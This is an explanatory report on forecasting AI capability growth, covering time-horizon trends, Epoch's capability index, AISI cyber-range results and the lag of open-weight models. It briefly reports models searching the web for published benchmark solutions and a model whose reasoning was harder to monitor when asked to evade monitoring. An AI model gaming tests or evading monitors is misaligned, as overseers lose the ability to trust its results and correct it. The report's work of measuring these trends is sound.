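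Errors of this kind affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human time is twice too long, every horizon is too, but the slope of the trend doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole analysis. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

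The newest estimates are fragile because there are few long tasks. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about fourteen and a half hours, the figure he remembered, to something like eight or twenty.

The reason is saturation, in which scores on an ordinary test bunch up near the top until they no longer distinguish between models. Lee's example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, but since 2024 frontier models have all scored between 88 and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise further. The flat scores are therefore not evidence that AI has stalled.

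A time horizon can keep rising as its test saturates, but the estimate stops being reliable. Testers need tasks that a model fails to find where its success rate falls to 50%. Without enough of those tasks, almost any high value fits the data. METR added a notice in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside several weeks for one.

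In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". New tasks help with saturation but can also change the trend, as METR found when it enlarged its suite in January. Forecasters should therefore check that two points on a chart come from the same tasks before drawing a line through them.

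A token budget, the limit on how much text a model may process while attempting a task, lowers the measured horizon. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens. This limit puts newer and older models under the same conditions, and without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But attackers don't have to keep to the limit. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, 2.5 million tokens cost at most $100. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, which would cost up to $4,000, and it thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. Recent models gain most from a larger budget, so the fixed limit probably understates both how fast ability has grown and how high it now is.

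The forecaster also has to decide where the trend begins. With the same 2026 estimates, METR's doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Over three years, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 48, 330 and 5,000. An early start includes models built with methods that developers have since replaced, while a late start leaves few models to fit. AISI begins in late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. This choice is sensible if the gains from that method continue, but the data can't show whether they will.

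### Many benchmarks, one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures general ability without using human time. Epoch AI built it from 41 benchmarks, so that it can compare models released years apart even after individual tests have saturated. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

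$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The curve is nearly the same as METR's, except that Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR uses human hours.

Nobody knows any of the three quantities beforehand. A model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Because these definitions depend on each other, a computer can estimate all three quantities together by searching for the values that best fit all the scores. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. For example, if models A and B share one benchmark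 and models B and C share another, A can be compared with C through B.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. Scores close to 0% or 100% carry little information, so the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

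Epoch AI calls an ECI value alone "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores on particular tests. The bank would need a similar conversion for a cyber test before it could learn anything about attacks from an ECI forecast.

Researchers also use the index to judge whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, lists detecting rapid accelerations among its uses. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the study's main estimate that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also reports that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled in pace since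 then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the study. Even with all the evidence, they could infer a doubled rate of progress from the index only if a point near the top of the scale represented as much improvement as a point lower down.

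### Does the scale have equal units?

Gregory Lewis thinks that no existing measure of AI has equal units. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) contrasts these measures with temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to ask how fast a room is warming. On a maths test, a pupil with six right answers out of ten is probably better at maths than one with four, but hardly 50% better. Scores of this kind can rank models but can't show that progress has accelerated, because the later steps on the scale may be smaller than the earlier ones.

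The size of each step in the ECI depends on its formula, which counts a rise from 27 to 50% on a benchmark as half as large as one from 50 to 88%. A quite different formula fits the data about as well, though Lewis accepts that switching formulas would not change the broad picture. He worries more about the benchmarks, because researchers design them to separate the models available at the time. The index began rising faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Many new mathematics and coding tests also appeared around then. They suited reasoning models and, by his estimate, separated models about one and a half times as sharply as older tests. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the tests, but he calls this far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could leave the same pattern.

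Lewis argues against using time horizons to measure capability by comparing two consecutive models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have added more capability than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Almost nobody believes that, so capability must grow more slowly than the horizon. Lewis suspects that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Steady improvement in models would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon, and the curve would reflect how long people take on harder tasks more than how AI improves.

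The natural defence of human time as a scale is that an hour is a fixed unit, zero hours means no work, and employers pay for labour by the hour. If a model could do either job, a criminal group that hires skilled intruders would save about twice as much on a two-hour job as on a one-hour job. Lewis grants some of this and regards economic measures as the least bad ones available, but he finds only a loose connection between human time and economic value. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of working software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain.

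In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested human time as a measure of difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data and found that it was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

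This result partly supports the defence. For much of the range, difficulty rises by a similar amount each time human time is multiplied by a given factor, so the hours are more than a convenient label. But Nguyen and Fithian also measure difficulty with an S-shaped formula, so Lewis's objection still partly applies to their work. They also see no guarantee that the pattern holds for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours that METR's data covered, and a forecast for 2030 would need it to hold there.

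Changing the scale can greatly alter a projection, though it doesn't affect which of two models did better or when a model first completed a particular task. If the best horizon goes from two hours to four in a year, adding two hours a year gives 12 hours after another four years, while doubling every year gives 64. With more models to compare, a forecaster can see which rule has fitted better so far. She can also correctly report that the horizon on a given set of tasks has been doubling faster, without claiming that AI in general is accelerating.

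She would do best to forecast something a tester could observe, such as a model completing 54-hour cyber tasks four times out of five by September 2028. The longest task in the suite behind AISI's 16-minute figure takes 12 hours, so someone would have to build a test with longer tasks before anyone could score her forecast.

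## Have capabilities kept rising from one generation to the next?

Tests published up to December 2026 show the best models improving at most of the tasks that testers have measured repeatedly, including cyber tasks. The results are much less consistent on how fast the models are improving. The bank's forecaster most needs the cyber results, which consist of trends across many small tasks and pass-or-fail results from attempts to break into a few simulated networks.

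### Eight months, then 4.7

AISI bases its trend on the same task suite that produced Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon. The tasks require skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacking web applications. A real attack also requires other skills. The model runs commands through simple software, within the 2.5-million-token limit.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months at both the 50% and 80% success rates. The February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is for the 80% success rate and is measured from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

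AISI fitted both lines to few models, and had even fewer in November, so some of the change may come from limited data. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out, so it didn't depend on any one of them. But that range understates the overall uncertainty, since AISI's November estimate lies far outside it.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, with near-perfect results on the six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 fell short on only one of these, and solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

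If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was eight hours in April 2026, the horizon had grown roughly 30-fold in the seven months since Sonnet 4.5, doubling about every six weeks. If AISI's times for the long tasks were double the true ones, the horizon was four hours and had still doubled at least every two months.

Six tasks are too few for a precise figure, though. A model with exactly an 80% chance on each task would solve all six about a quarter of the time. AISI also had only a few timed human attempts on these tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't show at what task length Mythos Preview starts to fail.

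Comparing successive models from one developer directly avoids the problem of timing humans. On AISI's expert-level problems, which resemble those in hacking competitions, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to gentic.news. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, which is too close to GPT-5.5's score to show reliably which of the two is better.

### A second series and its different answers

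An independent series of cyber time horizons began as one software engineer's hobby project. In mid-2025 the engineer applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five collections. The tasks ranged from commands an expert types in half a second to a competition problem that took the fastest human team 25 hours. On these tasks, the 50% horizon had doubled about every 5 months since 2019 and had reached 6 minutes.

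The engineer listed the study's weaknesses. Each model tried each task only once. Most of the human times were estimates made with help from AI, and all the long tasks came from hacking competitions. The models had almost certainly seen many of the problems during training, and the engineer several times caught a model searching the web for published solutions. A small model, o4-mini, also slightly outperformed OpenAI's larger o3, probably by chance.

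Lyptus Research later extended the series in work involving ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months measured from 2019, and 5.7 months measured from 2024. The table shows these estimates alongside AISI's and a figure that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks.

| Series | Tasks | Counted from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby study, mid-2025 | Cyber | 2019 | 5 months | 5.3× |
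| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | – | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

Estimates of how fast capabilities are rising depend a good deal on the starting date. Lyptus Research's doubling time is more than 40% shorter when measured from 2024 instead of 2019.

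It can't explain why the hobby study and Lyptus Research disagree about the period since 2019. The hobby study's models span 67 months, from GPT-2 to a model from June 2025. A doubling time of 5 months implies that the horizon grew about 11,000-fold in that time, while 9.8 months implies about 115-fold. Much of this gap probably comes from the oldest models, whose horizons are very hard to measure. The engineer reasonably gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on every competition problem, so their horizons depend on commands lasting a few seconds. An error in the horizon of a 2019 model tilts the whole trend line, because no other model is so far from the rest.

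The hobby study also timed its hardest problems by the first team to solve them in international competitions. Those teams are much faster than an ordinary professional, which makes the hardest tasks look short and lowers the best models' horizons. AISI limits the models by tokens, while the hobby study allowed 15 or 25 actions per problem in its competition sets. A tight limit lowers a new model's score more than an old model's if the old model would have failed anyway.

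The estimates that start in 2024 are closer together and describe the methods developers use now, so they are the better guide for the next year or two. Over three years, though, a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 200, and one of 5.7 months by about 80.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Testers using cyber ranges don't have to estimate how long a task would take a human, because they measure how far into the network the model gets. AISI's first two ranges simulated small company networks with no active defence, and the model began with access to a machine inside. One, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on an office network. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs machinery.

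The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap this large in the newer checkpoint's favour would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if the two checkpoints were equally good. The results on the Cooling Tower range are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because it completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before.

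AISI then built harder ranges. Constantin reports that Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to design, build and secure. It represents a company that does commercially sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy's designers planted no such path, so the range tests whether a model can discover and exploit one by itself.

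AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave it no further guidance. Zorz (2026) gives the median times and costs in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

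GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June, failed this test every time. GPT-6.2 Astra saturated it about five months later, when AISI tested the model in the second week of November. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A model that succeeds in every test run may still fail occasionally. If it succeeds 78% of the time, it has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The count for GPT-6 Astra also excludes unfinished runs, so it could overstate the model's reliability if those runs were going badly.

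Both Astra models succeeded every time, so only time and cost distinguish them. The newer model's median cost was 61% lower, partly because its list price is lower. At the old price, its median success would have cost about $210, still half as much as the older model's. This is a large gain in efficiency for an update within one generation.

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is larger but harder to interpret. In the GPT-6.2 release, OpenAI used the name Sol for a smaller and cheaper model than Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol was also a smaller model, some of the gap could come from size rather than from a new generation.

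The test conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and left out a security team. It also had to disable some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, as Zorz explains. A configuration error gave the models an unintended foothold inside the network, so they could skip a stage of the attack. The network was also small, with no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

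Other conditions worked against the models. The network ran automatic protection on its machines. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a skilled person directing the model could also have improved the results.

These caveats matter a great deal to a bank assessing the risk to its own network, but less when comparing model generations. If all three models were tested on the same network with the same error in it, the error can't explain why one always failed and the other two always succeeded.

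A second tester, Irregular, found a smaller difference between the same two generations. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on exercises that each tested one skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for the older model, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. The two scored almost the same on avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra also solved one longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before.

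The two sets of results are compatible because an attack with many steps fails if any one step fails, so modest gains on each skill can take a model from always failing to always succeeding. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was better protected than AISI's earlier ranges, but it wasn't fully hardened in that sense, because some defences were off and nobody was watching.

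OpenAI's own ratings also rose. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than "High" for cyber capability. The next level, "Critical", is for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI couldn't rule out "Critical". It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI considers its own results to support the rating for both models, as Constantin reports.

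### Software, research and general ability

METR's software tasks give a longer record. Results from the original suite, released in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). That summer, some observers thought a much larger jump was possible because developers were spending far more on training. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) revisited arguments for a horizon of about eight hours by then, whereas GPT-5 had reached about two and a quarter hours.

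He estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so progress had sped up without any very large jump. By the following March, Cotra found that similar expectations in her January forecast already looked much too cautious. Forecasters had therefore erred in both directions within a year, although the long-run trend kept rising.

In June 2026, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR had no tasks hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability, but judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Mythos 5 also generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI had already found a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview considerably stronger than the early one,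 so METR's comparison probably overstates the improvement between the two releases.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. The new figure lies between the 89 and 131 days that METR estimated with its previous suite for two different starting dates, so it doesn't clearly show a change of pace.

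Models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgement. They failed to design a useful evaluation and graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did, according to Newsroom America. Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June, when METR saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritise the wrong information on an open-ended research task.

These results show that judgement lags behind coding, but not that it has stopped improving, because a single round of testing can't show a trend. A task on which every model scores zero also has the same defect as a saturated one, because better and worse models get the same score. METR would need to repeat the tests on later models, or find easier versions that some models pass, before anyone could estimate a rate of improvement.

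Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* covers the widest range of abilities. Its scale is fixed by two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher, which gives a sense of how fast the frontier moved in those 14 months. The same gain can look much larger on one benchmark than on another. Based on the slopes Epoch AI gives for two of its benchmarks, a 20-point gain would take a model from 20% to about 95% on ARC-AGI, but only from 20% to about 55% on WeirdML.

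The index has risen faster since 2024 than before. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on several measures and found one on three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on the second version of WeirdML, in which models have no external tools, possibly because developers haven't focused their recent training on working without them. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration.

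Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Some cyber tasks are easy to check and others are hard. A computer can confirm that a model has broken into a system, much as it can confirm that a program runs, so fast progress on AISI's tasks fits the pattern. Irregular found no improvement in avoiding detection, which might fit too, although one pair of models is very little evidence.

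### How independent are these series?

Several organisations have found rapid improvement, but their findings are not fully independent. Most test the same few models, largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, so one unusually strong release raises all their trends at once. AISI, METR, the hobby study and Lyptus Research all measure ability by how long tasks take humans, using essentially the same formula. If difficulty for an AI doesn't rise steadily with human time, as Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, the problem affects all four. Nearly all the tasks also have answers that a computer can check.

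Some sources also draw on others. The doubled pace that Mowshowitz reports at Anthropic comes from METR's assessment but uses Epoch AI's index, so it can't be used to check that index. AISI calculated its figure of 4.2 months for software from METR's results. The hobby study's hardest problems came from Cybench, a benchmark Dean also used for the *AI 2027* forecast, so its trend is not a fully independent test of his.

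Statisticians have a simple way to show what overlap costs. If $n$ estimates are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is worth as much as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

fully independent estimates. With five series and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation between these series, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but five studies that agree could easily be worth no more than two.

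The overlap weakens the estimates of speed more than the finding that models have improved. An error in the time people take to complete the tasks could change a doubling time from five months to eight, but it wouldn't affect whether GPT-6 Astra can break into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to enter. The testers also work for different organizations and wrote many of their tasks separately. AISI and Irregular both found GPT-6 Astra stronger than its predecessor on tests that don't depend on human completion times.

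Both trends give limited information about individual releases. AISI fits its line to the most capable models at each date, so it tracks the best scores, like the running maximum. METR measures only some models and may skip a release entirely. If a developer released a new generation that was no better than its last, it would probably not show up on either chart.

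## Does every new model beat the one before it?

To find out whether each new model beats the last, a forecaster has to compare releases one at a time. She also has to check who can get the new model and who switches to it.

### Scores from one release to the next

Epoch AI publishes scores on its general capabilities index for models released since 2023. Of the 58 models on its list from January to mid-August 2026, four set a record. Most of the others were small versions or came from developers behind the frontier, so they were unlikely to set one. A fairer test compares each developer's main models with one another. The table does this for five model lines, leaving out variants such as GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 Pro.

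| Line | Models in order | Steps | Falls in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 | 6 | None |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | 5 | 5.1, by 0.4 points |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 2.5 (March 2025), 2.5 (May), 2.5 (June), 3, 3.1 | 4 | 2.5 (May), by 1.6 points |
| Grok (xAI) | 3, 4, 4.20, 4.3 Beta, 4.5, 4.6 | 5 | 4.3 Beta, by 2.9 points |
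| GLM (Z.ai) | 4.6, 4.7, 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 4 | None |

The score rose in 21 of the 24 steps and fell in three. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are too wide for any of these falls to be certain, and some of the rises are no more certain. Opus 4.7, for example, scored only one point above Opus 4.6.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 look worse than they were. GPT-4.5, released in February, scored 137.6, five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. But GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, and it beat GPT-4o, the company's previous main model without reasoning, by eight points. Whether it was an improvement depends on which model counts as its predecessor. GPT-5, released in August, disappointed forecasters who had expected a leap. It scored 150.0 when Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 150.1, so it was an ordinary step. GPT-5 is one of the 13 models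 used to fit that line, which makes the close match a little less surprising.

An overall score can rise while a model gets worse at particular skills. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's general index and was much less likely to make up an answer. But Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on a test of paid work from 44 occupations. On the usual version of the Elo scale, that gap means the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

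Programming scores are just as uneven for these two models and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In this table, Artificial Analysis tested the OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested the Anthropic ones.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37% | 56% | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| DeepSWE | 72% | 68% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| FrontierCode, main set | – | – | 53.5% | 50.9% |

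Both newer models made large gains on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, but scored lower elsewhere. Drops of two or three points could easily be due to chance. On DeepSWE, OpenAI got the opposite result for its own models, with Astra slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Rival developers' models are harder to rank. *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates Epoch AI's index using only the benchmarks from one field. GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics but trailed the earlier Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Artificial Analysis found the two level on its programming index, while OpenAI's launch figures showed Astra ahead on all five programming tests that include both. Epoch AI's result is consistent with its earlier pattern of findings in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which found that most generations of Claude had been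 better at software engineering than their overall scores would suggest. A model can therefore set an overall record without setting one in the field a particular user cares about.

GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra more consistently. It scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a science test, each at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). It also broke into AISI's hardest range in much less time. But Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that early testers saw the GPT-6.2 models get stuck in unproductive loops, stop before finishing a task and give confusing answers. OpenAI thinks some of these testers used a version without the last-minute improvements that customers got.

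### Why a successor can be worse

Developers sell small versions of a new model alongside the large one, and these can be weaker than an older large model. GPT-5.4 Mini, from March 2026, scored four points lower on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5.2, from the previous December.

Developers also choose what to train for. On Artificial Analysis' test of paid work, GPT-6 Astra took about 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taking fewer turns saves money, but it may help explain Astra's lower score. Greater ability can also make a model harder to monitor. When OpenAI asked the models to evade monitoring, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps.

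Safeguards can make a stronger model less useful for cyber work. Without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. But the version of Astra that OpenAI launched refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. Defenders need these demonstrations to decide which flaws are urgent. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions within weeks through a programme called Daybreak. Until then, a bank's security team could have got more help from a weaker model that would write these exploits.

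Safeguards can also distort comparisons. OpenAI gave Fable 5.1 a medical test and substituted answers from Claude Opus 5 wherever Anthropic's system refused. The combined score was 58.1%, below Fable 5's 60.9%, but it partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

### Better models under the same name

A model can also improve without getting a new name. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's office-network range twice as often as the early one, and Epoch AI now lists the early version separately in its cyber index. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and another version under the same name in August. The August version scored six points higher on Epoch AI's general index. The frontier takes about five months to gain that much at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

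Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 still scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%, according to KrASIA. A forecaster who records a test result should therefore note the exact version and the date.

How much a new model improves on the last can also depend on the version of the test. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-6 Astra scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.5 points below Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' general index. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra was 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1. All three models also scored lower than before, so the firm had evidently moved to a harder set of tests, which turned Astra's negligible improvement over Sol into a large one.

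### Who can get the new model?

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, but organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2. Approved defenders therefore get more help with security work than everyone else. Even customers with permission may not switch to a new model immediately. OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra off by default in company accounts at launch, so staff couldn't use it until an administrator turned it on.

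Developers can change or retire a closed model, and governments can force them to withdraw one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when a US export order led Anthropic to disable its two best models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A bank that relies on one closed model for its defences needs a substitute ready.

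Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, so the set of open-weight models available to attackers only grows. Restrictions on a closed model can hold attackers back until an open-weight model catches up, so the length of that delay matters for a cyber forecast.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber work. AISI tested the open-weight models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges. It then matched each one to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, a lag of 4 months. On the office-network range, it got only as far as Opus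 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of nearly 7 months. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models were about 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on its cyber index, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks to those in its general index. The estimate was based on GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model. It doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, because the July estimate used different tests and an older model.

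Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. If Epoch AI counted back from then, the model matched the best closed models of January or February 2026. AISI's closest match on the short tasks was also from February. So neither estimate includes an open-weight model that had caught up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought April's large jump in cyber ability. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will repeat that jump.

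Another open-weight model has since matched part of it. In July AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, about three months after a closed model first completed such an attack. But the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

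The lag also varies by skill. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, far below Mythos 5's 78%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. So open-weight models might help attackers find flaws well before they are as helpful with the rest of an attack. Epoch AI cautions that developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for benchmarks, which would make the real gap wider than the gap in scores.

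Attackers may also have to wait for the weights after a developer announces a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

### How quickly do people switch?

There is much less evidence about use than about ability. Ordinary users often have little reason to move to the most capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks but considers it not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Price can encourage or discourage a switch. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the model it replaced, as Willison notes, while GPT-6 Astra launched at two and a half times the per-token price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

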